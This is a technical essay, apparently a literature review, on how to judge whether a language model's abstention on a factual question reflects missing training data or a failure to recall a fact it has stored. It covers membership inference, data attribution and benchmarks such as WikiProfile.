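| 0.68 | 5% false positives | 16% | 5% | 3.25 | 76% |
| 0.59 | midpoint | 56% | 44% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.59 | 5% false positives | 9% | 5% | 1.9 | 65% |

The lower AUC is the average for zlib on pretraining text. A negative result is even weaker evidence at the strict threshold. With an AUC of 0.68, the test returns a negative for 84% of members and 95% of non-members, so a negative result lowers a 50% probability of membership only to 47%.

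These figures also hold only if the assessor has set the threshold correctly. That requires a set of texts known to be in the model's training data and a matched set known not to be, and developers of closed models supply neither.

### From a page to a fact

Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that a model's corpus contains the Radio X article. If it doesn't, there is still a 60% chance that another page in the corpus names the Boardwalk. The probability that the corpus states the fact is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. The assessor then checks for the article using a test with an AUC of 0.68 and the midpoint threshold. A positive result raises the probability for the article to 63% and for the fact to 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.6, or 85%. A negative result lowers the probability for the fact to 75%. Even proof that the corpus lacked the article would lower it only to 60%, the chance that another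 page names the Boardwalk.

The test may also give a positive result because the model has learned the fact, not the page. Suppose the model learned about the Boardwalk elsewhere, and this raised the probability of "Boardwalk" at the key point in a 200-token passage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. The log-probability of that token rises by ln 500, or 6.2 nats, which lowers the average loss over the passage by 0.031 nats per token. That is more than the 0.022 nats from one exposure to a whole document. A model that never trained on the article could then look as if it had, because it has learned where Oasis played. This result would be useful to an assessor who wants to know whether the model stored the fact, but the probability of "Boardwalk" alone would be clearer evidence than a score for the whole page.

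It isn't always clear what counts as a member, either. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership as blurred, since a non-member can overlap heavily with the training data and a lightly edited member may no longer match it. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag close neighbours of a member as members too. They conclude that a test can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on. This would be a serious flaw in a copyright case, but it matters less when judging whether a model should have known a fact, provided that the similar texts also state that fact.

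In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models from scratch and looked for 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Many of these had near-copies or shorter fragments left in the data, while others followed a pattern, such as counting, that the model could continue without having memorised the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the models completed only about 1% of the passages.

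*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. A distinctive paragraph about a gig in Manchester is less likely than boilerplate to have near-copies, although news syndication and copied biographies do create some.

### Can a test prove that a developer used a text?

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that these tests can't prove a text was in the training data, at least for ordinary texts and closed models. To show that a developer used an article, an accuser has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer hadn't used it. That requires knowing how often the test would flag the article in models trained on the same data without it, and nobody outside the company can train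 such models. Measuring how often the test flags other texts under the existing model is no substitute, because the article may have a low loss for some other reason specific to it.

They argue that choosing the comparison texts more carefully doesn't help either. Articles from after the cutoff differ in content from earlier ones. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have stopped collecting from that source much earlier, in which case none of them is in the training data. Unpublished drafts of the same article avoid the date problem, but publishing an article changes the rest of the web.

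They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the real text a lower loss than a copy with the other name, because so many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter. The Boardwalk calculation above has the same problem on a smaller scale.

An assessor could accept a modest likelihood ratio, because they don't need proof that would satisfy a court. But the ratio's denominator is the false-positive rate, so an error in that rate can change the conclusion. If the strict test catches 16% of members and the assessor believes it flags 5% of non-members, a positive result has a ratio of 3.2. If the test really flags 15% of non-members similar to this text, the ratio is about 1.1 and the result is almost worthless as evidence.

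Yang and colleagues try to correct for differences in content between the training data and the available non-members. They use those non-members to learn how the score depends on a text's content, then predict what non-members resembling the training data would have scored. They also estimate how much this extrapolation inflates the apparent leak and subtract that amount. However, their method starts with a set of known members, which someone assessing a closed model usually lacks.

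### Testing many texts together

*Dataset inference* tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. It averages scores over many texts, which makes a weak signal detectable. For example, an AUC of 0.59 implies that the scores of members and non-members differ by 0.32 standard deviations, so the average of 100 independent members lies 3.2 standard errors above the average expected for non-members. Averaging can also turn a small mismatch in topic or style into a false positive, so the method needs held-out texts from exactly the same source.

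*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make comparison texts. Web pages and code contain many random strings, such as shortened web addresses and cryptographic hashes (fixed-length codes that software computes from files), and anyone can generate more of the same kind. For each real string, the researchers made 127 new ones and ranked all 128 by how strongly several membership tests indicated that each was in the training data. If the model never trained on the collection containing the real strings, each real string is equally likely to take any rank. A statistical test then checks whether the ranks of 100 real strings differ from that even spread.

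At a 1% significance level, the method correctly flagged every training collection tested on three Pythia models and OLMo 7B. It flagged none of the held-out collections, but there were only seven of these tests, so we would expect no false positives even from a somewhat worse method. A better reason to trust it is that the real and generated strings come from the same random process. This requires care, because generating strings with the wrong mix of capital and lowercase letters caused false positives. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on most closed models.

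*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only the model's text output and a service that lets customers fine-tune it. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of a collection and measures how much its completions change on the rest. Completions should change more if the model trained on the collection before, because fine-tuning brings back what it had learned. Texts known not to be in the training data (non-members) provide the baseline. On Pythia-410M, the test distinguished members from matched non-members from the Pile with an AUC of 0.979.

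A test on GPT-3.5 with two sets of books gave a *p*-value of 0.00006 for the members (books labeled as part of the training data) and 0.711 for the non-members. The members in the benchmark are famous books and the non-members appeared after 2023, so age or fame could explain part of the difference.

For a single fact, a positive result for Radio X's archive would be about as useful as finding the site on a developer's list of sources. An assessor might instead collect every known page about the gig and test those together, but the test would also need matched pages about the same gig that the developer could not have used, and there would be none.

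### Planted strings and long quotations

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that can apply to one page. A publisher can hide a random string in the page before a crawler collects it. Suppose the publisher picks the string from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the model later gives the real string a lower loss than all the others. Without training on the page, this would happen at most once in 1,000 times. In general, if the set of possible strings is *X* and the publisher accepts any rank up to *k*:

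$$\text{false-positive rate}\le\frac{k}{|X|}$$

The bound holds only if the string is meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. If the page also states where Oasis first played, a positive result is strong evidence that the model was exposed to that fact. But someone must have planted the string before the developer collected the page, so the method is useless for most abstentions today, though publishers can use it to prepare for future models.

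A shortened web address already on the page could serve the same purpose if it appears nowhere else. It would rank first among 128 candidates by chance less than 1% of the time. But a single address would seldom rank first even if the model had trained on the page, because one string gives a weak signal. Across the whole Pile, the best score that Rossi and colleagues tried had an AUC of only 0.587 for Pythia-12B.

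The other accepted evidence is a long quotation. If a short prompt makes the model produce about 50 tokens of distinctive text word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. Experiments by Liu and colleagues make it less certain that the training data included one particular page, since the model could have learned the text from a near-copy. But they hardly weaken the case that the training data contained the fact, as long as the near-copy also includes the sentence that states it.

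Long quotation is therefore the most useful of these methods for judging a single abstention. An assessor can give the model the opening of the Radio X article, without the club's name, and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces the next sentences exactly, including the one that places the gig at the Boardwalk, then almost certainly the training data stated the fact and the weights store it. In that case, the earlier "I don't know" was a recall failure, which counts as a fault under both the exposure and storage standards.

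If the model fails to reproduce the quotation, that is very weak evidence that the article wasn't in the training data, since models memorise few ordinary articles word for word. Membership tests may detect texts that can't be extracted, but not reliably. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well LiRA, a membership test, detected it. If the model continues the article in its own words but still names the Boardwalk, the assessor learns a good deal about what the model has stored, though little about whether it was trained on the article.

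## Tracing an answer to the documents that produced it

A developer doesn't need membership inference because it can look up whether it trained on a page. But the lookup doesn't show which pages the model learned a fact from. *Data attribution* methods rank training documents by their effect on a particular output, or by how well they support it. For the Oasis question, an ideal method would put the pages from which the model learned about the Boardwalk at the top.

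### The effect of leaving a document out

In principle, measuring a document's effect on an answer is simple. The developer trains the model again without the document and checks how much less probable the answer has become. That would take one training run per document, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model with *influence functions*, a technique from statistics. For a training document *z* and a query *q* (a question together with the answer to trace), the influence is:

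$$I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

*L* is the loss and θ the model's weights. The query gradient, ∇*L*(*q*), gives how fast the loss on the answer changes as each weight changes. The document gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), does the same for the document. If the two gradients point the same way, a change in the weights that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss over the corpus curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how the weights would change without the document. Removing *z* from a corpus of *n* documents raises the loss on the answer by about *I*/*n*, where *I* is the document's influence, so a positive influence means that the document helped.

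Suppose a model had only two weights, with a query gradient of (3, 1) and a document gradient of (1, 2). Without the Hessian, the score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and most of it comes from the first weight. If the loss curves sharply along the first weight (10) and gently along the second (0.5), the score becomes 3 ÷ 10 + 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4.3, and nearly all of it comes from the second weight. The first weight now contributes little because many other documents depend on it, so it would hardly move if this one were missing.

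The calculation requires the model's weights to compute both gradients, the text of each document to compute that document's gradient, and a large sample of the corpus to estimate the Hessian. For a closed model, only the developer has all of these. With an open-weight model, an outsider could compute a score for the Radio X article and estimate the Hessian from a stand-in corpus. But a high score would show only that training on such a page helps the model produce the answer, not that the developer trained on it.

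Even a developer has to approximate, because the Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, far too many to store or invert. One method, EK-FAC, estimates the Hessian layer by layer. Another, TRAK, first compresses each gradient with a random projection. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

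### Where the estimate fails

The formula for influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train that long. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly, and interpret them as estimating a smaller, more local change to the trained model. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor results in most of the settings it covers.

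Even a perfect estimate of each page's influence can miss the sources of a fact that many pages repeat. If fifty pages in the corpus place the gig at the Boardwalk, removing one probably won't change the model's answer. Each page's true leave-one-out effect is then close to zero, although the model learned the fact from the fifty together. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this redundancy as a weakness of influence functions. Low scores for every page therefore don't show that the corpus lacked the fact.

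Grosse and colleagues found that a training text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query. A page saying that the Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis show could therefore get a low score for a query that names the band first. That low score may be accurate, since models confirm some facts less often when a question reverses the order of the names.

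### Influence is not entailment

A document *entails* a fact if a reader could conclude from it that the fact is true. An assessor applying the exposure standard wants documents that entail the fact, while influence functions are meant to find documents that change the model's output. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two by fine-tuning a model on sentences labelled with the facts they express. BM25, which ranks documents by keywords without using the model, found the sentences expressing a given fact more often than the gradient methods did. Part of the reason may be *saturation*. If a model has already learned a fact, another sentence stating it produces only a small gradient.

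Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran the first test of this kind on a complete pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and traced 5,415 facts with a method called TrackStar. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects it for curvature, downweights features the test questions share, such as phrasing, and scales every gradient to the same length. The scaling matters because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients. In a version without the curvature correction, removing the scaling cut the share of facts for which one of the top ten passages entailed the fact from 39.3% to 1.5%.

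To measure influence, the researchers took one extra training step on each of the top ten passages and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They call this increase a *tail-patch* score. The table also gives the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first entailing passage.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Entailing passage in top ten | Tail-patch (percentage points) |
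|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko (compares meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer. But the tail-patch test, which measures how much one training step on a passage raises that probability, favours TrackStar. TrackStar ranks passages by gradient similarity, which predicts the effect of a single step almost exactly. The test also gives low scores to passages the model has already learned all it can from. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences labelled as stating the fact scored only +0.52, compared with +0.90 for the ones TrackStar chose. So a low score for a page about the Boardwalk gig would not show that the model learned nothing from it during its original training.

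Many of the influential passages don't state the answer but could help the model guess it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may rely on an association between names and nationalities. When the question was about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. A developer could use TrackStar to check whether a model that names the Boardwalk learned about the gig or only that the club was a popular Manchester venue. But the method is noisy, and when the question was which city Cadillac was founded in, it ranked a podcast about comics first.

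In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence scores against real retraining. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned. They then removed every sentence that named both the subject and the answer of one of those facts, along with most sentences that named only one of the two if that one was fairly rare, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did not learn 261 of the facts. The removed sentences had clearly mattered for these facts, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly. Even with the best method, at most 26% of the top ten sentences named both subject and answer. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top ten named only one of them.

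The first model chose the right answer for 20.5% of 3,221 facts, or about 660, and the retrained model still got roughly 400 of those right despite the deletion. It probably got some right because the filter missed a mention, and others because the test was multiple choice and it could work out a likely answer from related text. The models were tiny by current standards, and Chang and colleagues found that influence and entailment agree more closely as models grow and train for longer. Neither result measures how closely influence and entailment agree in frontier models.

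### When many documents state the fact

On real text, it is hard to tell why an attribution method fails, because facts differ in how often and in what words the corpus states them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to vary one such property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the constant value returned by a made-up function, so that only their own documents could have been the source. They wrote between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each fact. For a fact with *N* documents, they measured the share that a method ranked in its top *N*.

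TRAK's recall was about 0.9 when each fact had one document, but below 0.1 when each had 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and most other gradient methods did badly throughout. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test questions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 still did well, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts. Low recall matters less to an assessor who wants to know only whether the corpus stated a fact, because one correct document is enough. With 50 documents per fact, a recall of 0.1 still means about five correct documents in the top 50.

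Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to *dilution*. A document's score is an average over all its tokens, but only a few express the fact. Suppose a 200-token page about Oasis has five tokens that score 8 for the Boardwalk query and 195 that score zero, for an average of 0.2. A page about Manchester nightlife whose tokens all score 0.3 ranks above it. If the method averages only each page's ten highest-scoring tokens, the Oasis page scores 4 and the nightlife page still scores 0.3.

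The usual loss makes dilution worse. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token, the gradient of the loss is related to the gradient of the negative *log-odds* by:

$$\nabla(-\ln p)=(1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. If the model has learned the fact and gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.99 on the page, the factor is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for an unremarkable word with a probability of 0.5. The factor therefore shrinks the gradient of the word that states the fact 50 times as much as that of the unremarkable word. Using log-odds gradients removes the factor.

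In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distracting documents, the plain gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds gradients raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all the tests, the two changes together raised recall by between 35 percentage points (for TrackStar) and 72 (for the plain gradient method).

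The log-odds gradients also helped on the real facts from the benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues. When the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 40% with log-odds gradients and by 8% without them. For EK-FAC, the drops were 46% and 30%. Choosing the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark. All of these experiments fine-tuned models on small collections, at most a few thousand documents for the 50-fact test, so the gains may be smaller in a corpus of hundreds of millions.

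### Pages that resemble the source

A page on the history of the Boardwalk might mention Oasis and the basement rehearsals but not the gig. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether tracing methods can tell such pages from real sources. They used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented subjects, continued pretraining nine open-weight models on them, and asked questions about the articles. For each article, they also made "anti-documents" that kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the questions.

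The best of eleven text-matching methods, a set that did not include BM25, placed a true source in the top ten for 37.3% of answers on average. A ranker the researchers trained to tell sources from look-alikes did so for 52.2%. Both did much better on plain questions (55.7% for the best text-matching method and 77.2% for the trained ranker) than on indirect ones (12.0% and 17.7%).

To use such a ranker, a developer would first need examples of answers with known sources, which it could create by adding invented articles to its own training data. The ranker finds documents that support an answer, and Li and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't show that a document caused the answer. Finding support is still enough to judge whether the model was exposed to the fact in training.

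### Tracing an answer the model withheld

Unlike OLMoTrace, influence functions still work when a model abstains, because *q* can be any text, including text the model didn't produce. Chang and colleagues traced the correct answer for every question in their test, including the 1,592 their model got wrong. For the Oasis abstention, a developer can compute the query gradient for "the Boardwalk" and rank the documents in the corpus by their influence on that answer.

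The finished assistant may give "the Boardwalk" a low probability mainly because it is likely to respond "I don't know" instead. The gradient would then point partly towards documents that make the model more likely to answer questions of any kind. A developer can probably avoid most of this problem by using the checkpoint saved before post-training and prompting it with "Oasis played their first gig at the".

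Subtracting each document's influence on a wrong answer, such as another Manchester club, from its influence on the correct answer should also filter out pages that are only about local venues. In experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, however, this contrast changed the ranking of sentences for facts only slightly. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model slightly to make a piece of text more or less likely, then check which training samples' losses change most. A developer could do the same with a sentence that states the withheld answer.

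If a page near the top of any of these rankings states where the gig took place, the corpus contained the fact, so by the exposure standard the model was at fault for abstaining. The ranking does not show that the model stored the fact. A page can score highly because the model has learned little from it and would still benefit from another training step.

The developer can also trace the words "I don't know" to find out why the model abstained. The relevant documents are then more likely to be post-training examples than web pages. A single reply is a poor starting point, because attribution from single examples can favour texts with similar wording over texts with similar meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, which means the top results might just be other texts containing "I don't know".

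Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, computed which fine-tuning examples had the most influence on whether four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters abstained from answering 300 questions. Most of the questions had no known answer or were based on a false premise. One example that supposedly encouraged abstention was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the sample reply declined because she is fictional. One that supposedly discouraged it asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the sample reply compared them anyway.

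The researchers then changed the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking and fine-tuned the models again. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the models abstained from unanswerable questions, sometimes in the wrong direction. Yet influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of deletion. Rewriting the replies worked much better. The models abstained more when the selected examples were rewritten to end in an abstention, and less when they were rewritten to end in an answer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

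So if a developer reports that a hundred post-training examples had the most influence on "I don't know", those examples are probably relevant to abstention, but this doesn't show that the model would have named the Boardwalk without them. The experiments concerned questions that a model should decline, and abstaining on an answerable question may have other causes, including rewards for the model's own replies, which Luo and colleagues did not study.

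### What to ask a developer for

The most useful request an outsider can make, and the easiest to carry out, is for the developer to search the training corpus for the fact with BM25 and have someone read the top passages. Results from Chang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much finding no passage that states the fact should lower the probability of exposure. Suppose the outsider starts with an 80% probability of exposure, or odds of 4 to 1, and assumes that a careful reader never accepts a passage that doesn't state the fact. BM25 had no entailing passage in its top ten for 15.5% of facts, so a miss lowers the odds to 0.62 to 1, a probability of 38%. TrackStar had none for 48.5%, so a miss lowers the probability only to 66%.

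Those rates come from an automatic judge. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it had accepted did not entail the fact. The rates may also be worse for obscure facts, so the assessor should ask the developer to repeat the search for similar facts that the corpus is known to state. Questions about events after the model's release are a good test for false matches, because the search should find nothing.

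Influence scores are worth requesting only for the passages that the search finds. *Traceprop* (2026) estimates that preparing to trace a finished model takes one or two extra passes over its entire training data, unless the developer saved the gradients during training. TrackStar's index of C4 took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate per token, an index of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes. Scoring a few hundred passages about Oasis would take very little computation and storage by comparison, and could show whether the pages that state the fact had more effect on the answer than the pages about the rehearsals.

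To find out whether post-training caused the abstention, the developer would have to change that training. It could rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstaining, rewrite the highest-ranked replies to answer their questions, and repeat the fine-tuning. None of the rewritten examples should mention the gig. If the new model names the Boardwalk, the pretrained weights probably held the fact and the original abstention was a recall failure. But the new model will also guess more often, so the developer should test it on bands whose first venue is not in the corpus. If it names the right club for 5% of those bands, a correct answer about Oasis is strong evidence that the weights held the fact, whereas at 40% the evidence would be weak.

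## Testing whether the model has the fact stored

Searching the training corpus or repeating the fine-tuning requires the developer's help, but an assessor can instead test the model itself. A prompt is fair if it doesn't reveal the answer and the model can't look it up. If the model produces a hard-to-guess fact in reply to even one fair prompt, its weights hold that fact, which meets the storage standard. The fact also very likely appeared in the training data, since a model can seldom infer a surprising name from other facts.

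A failure is much weaker evidence, so it is worth trying several kinds of prompt, starting with those that need the least access.

| Test | For the Oasis question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and rephrasing | ask many times, in different words | text replies |
| Multiple choice | offer the Boardwalk and three other clubs | text replies |
| Original context | give the start of an article, up to the club's name | text replies |
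| Extended thinking | let the model reason before it answers | text replies |
| First-token cue | begin the reply with the first token of "Boardwalk" | control over the start of the reply |
| Probe | train a classifier on the model's internal states | weights |

### Asking again

If the model abstains, the simplest test is to repeat the question and tell it to guess. Replies vary because the model picks each token partly at random. If each reply has a probability *p* of naming the Boardwalk, the chance that at least one of *k* replies names it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 2%, that chance is 15% for 8 replies and 87% for 100.

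Rare correct answers can reflect a stored fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own rare correct answers made the model give those answers reliably, and attributes this to better access to facts the model already had. But a model that picks at random from 20 Manchester clubs will also name the correct one, the Boardwalk, about five times in 100 replies. The assessor therefore has to check whether the right answer appears more often than it would by guessing.

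Rewording the question probably adds little. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded like their source text with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in accuracy in any of 104 comparisons. A new wording may still help with a particular fact, since gains on some facts and losses on others would cancel out in the overall accuracy. The RedirectQA results suggest that using a different name for the subject is more likely to matter.

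Multiple-choice questions test whether the model recognises the answer. Calderon and colleagues offer four options and ask each question eight times, shuffling the options so that the right one appears twice in each position. The model passes if more than half of its replies are right. A model that guessed independently each time would pass 2.7% of the time. Shuffling corrects for a preference for a position, but not for a fixed bias towards one of the answers.

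### Restoring the original context

A model may produce a fact more readily in the kind of text where it learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues take the opening of a Wikipedia article and cut it off just before the answer. One passage introduces the Scottish band Love and Money, names three founding members, and stops after "along with bassist". A model that has stored the fact should continue with "Bobby Paterson".

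Assistants are trained to answer questions, so they may continue such a passage in some other plausible way. A second version therefore keeps the context but replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. In both versions the model has to answer without thinking first, so that it is less likely to work the answer out.

The context must not make the answer easy to guess. An article that mentions Oasis rehearsing in the basement of the Boardwalk is an unfair prompt for the question about the first show. The bassist's name is a better target because little in the passage hints at it.

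### What WikiProfile found

WikiProfile, which Calderon and colleagues released in February 2026, applies these tests to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact has ten questions:

- two that restore the original context, to test storage
- four ordinary questions, to test recall: two direct and two reverse, each pair in two wordings
- a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question.

A direct question asks for the name that comes second in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the first. The researchers asked 13 models all ten questions, eight times each, with and without thinking, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade about 4.5 million replies. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable replies are right. The researchers count a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of the two context questions, and as known if it passes all four ordinary questions.

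The table gives the share of all facts in each category for five of the models.

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

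Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models store 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. Larger Gemma models store far more facts than smaller ones, but recall failures make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

The researchers also compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least-viewed pages, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. For a strong model, obscurity therefore seems to affect recall much more than storage, at least among facts prominent enough for the opening of a Wikipedia article. By the storage standard, abstaining on even an obscure fact of this kind would often be a fault.

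### How much of the gap is recall failure?

A model needs only one success out of two to count as having stored a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. If it passed each ordinary question 95% of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 81% of the time, and the benchmark would record a recall failure for the other 19% of stored facts.

A model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, which reduces this effect, but it is still large for GPT-5. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65% (61.6 ÷ 95.3). An assessor judging one abstention on a direct question should therefore expect a recall failure rate nearer 17% than 35%, though 17% is still high.

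A model can meet the storage criterion by guessing, and it only has to pass one of two tasks. If it could guess the answer from the context 5% of the time on each task, it would pass at least one up to 10% of the time. Calderon and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model screen out guessable answers, but a stronger model may still guess some answers from clues that the screener missed. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14.3% of the facts, so a model that small can't guess many of the answers from the passages. A frontier model would guess better. Testing it on the same kind of tasks, built from articles about events after its release, would measure how often it guesses correctly.

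Faulty questions seem to explain little of the gap. The researchers checked 50 facts that three of four frontier models got wrong, and found errors in only three of the facts.

WikiProfile doesn't measure whether a model saw a fact in training. Calderon and colleagues reasonably presume that the models trained on Wikipedia, but they didn't search any training corpus for the facts. One question asks which institution received a fossil on loan in December 2024. Gemma 3's stated cutoff is August 2024, so if it failed to produce the answer, the benchmark would record a storage failure for a fact that probably wasn't in its training data.

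The failures in WikiProfile are mostly wrong answers, so applying its results to abstentions requires a further inference. The prompts told models to respond only with the answer. The scores exclude "I don't know" replies, and fewer than 5% of replies were ungradable for this or any other reason. The benchmark therefore measures how often models answer incorrectly when they have stored the right answer, not how often they abstain.

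Abstentions may well be more common on facts that a model hasn't stored. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro is ten times as likely to abstain on those as on facts it has stored. For a fact like those in WikiProfile, an abstention would then lower the odds that the model has stored it from about 49:1 to 4.9:1, a probability of 83%. The tenfold figure is invented, and the assessor would have to measure the real one for the model in question.

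### Reverse questions

The gap between direct and reverse questions is a mild form of the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to give A when asked about B. For example, it may be unable to name the band that made its debut at the Boardwalk.

Calderon and colleagues argue that this is a failure of recall, not storage. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. These results are better evidence than the multiple-choice scores in *Knowing but Not Saying*, because WikiProfile tests the same facts in both formats.

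But the model could also pass without any stored link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Once "Oasis" is on the list of options, the model can use the fact in its original direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, and check whether it fits the question.

Other work suggests that models store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence of a single representation serving both directions in models trained with methods that mitigate the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on only one direction scores the correct reverse answer no higher than the wrong ones. Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggest that word order in the training data causes the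 failure. Models trained on facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in the two directions.

An assessor should therefore test a fact in the direction of the original question first. If the model names the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis but abstains when asked about the Boardwalk, its weights hold the fact, so the abstention counts as a recall failure. This failure is less serious than abstaining when asked about Oasis, since the model may be unable to retrieve the band directly from the club.

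A reversed question must also have a single right answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names doesn't always produce a valid question. For example, many bands may have played their first show at the Boardwalk, so the question needs more detail to identify the intended band. Calderon and colleagues discarded 31.5% of their remaining candidate facts when they checked whether each fact's two questions formed a valid and non-trivial pair.

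### Letting the model think

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the WikiProfile facts that they had stored but could not recall without thinking, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, thinking added 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The gap may shrink because a model that thinks can list possible answers and check each one in the direction it learned.

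Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models with simple facts. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions from three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. In one of the two datasets, about 90% of the questions needed only one step. The gains were no clearer on the rest, though there were only 97.

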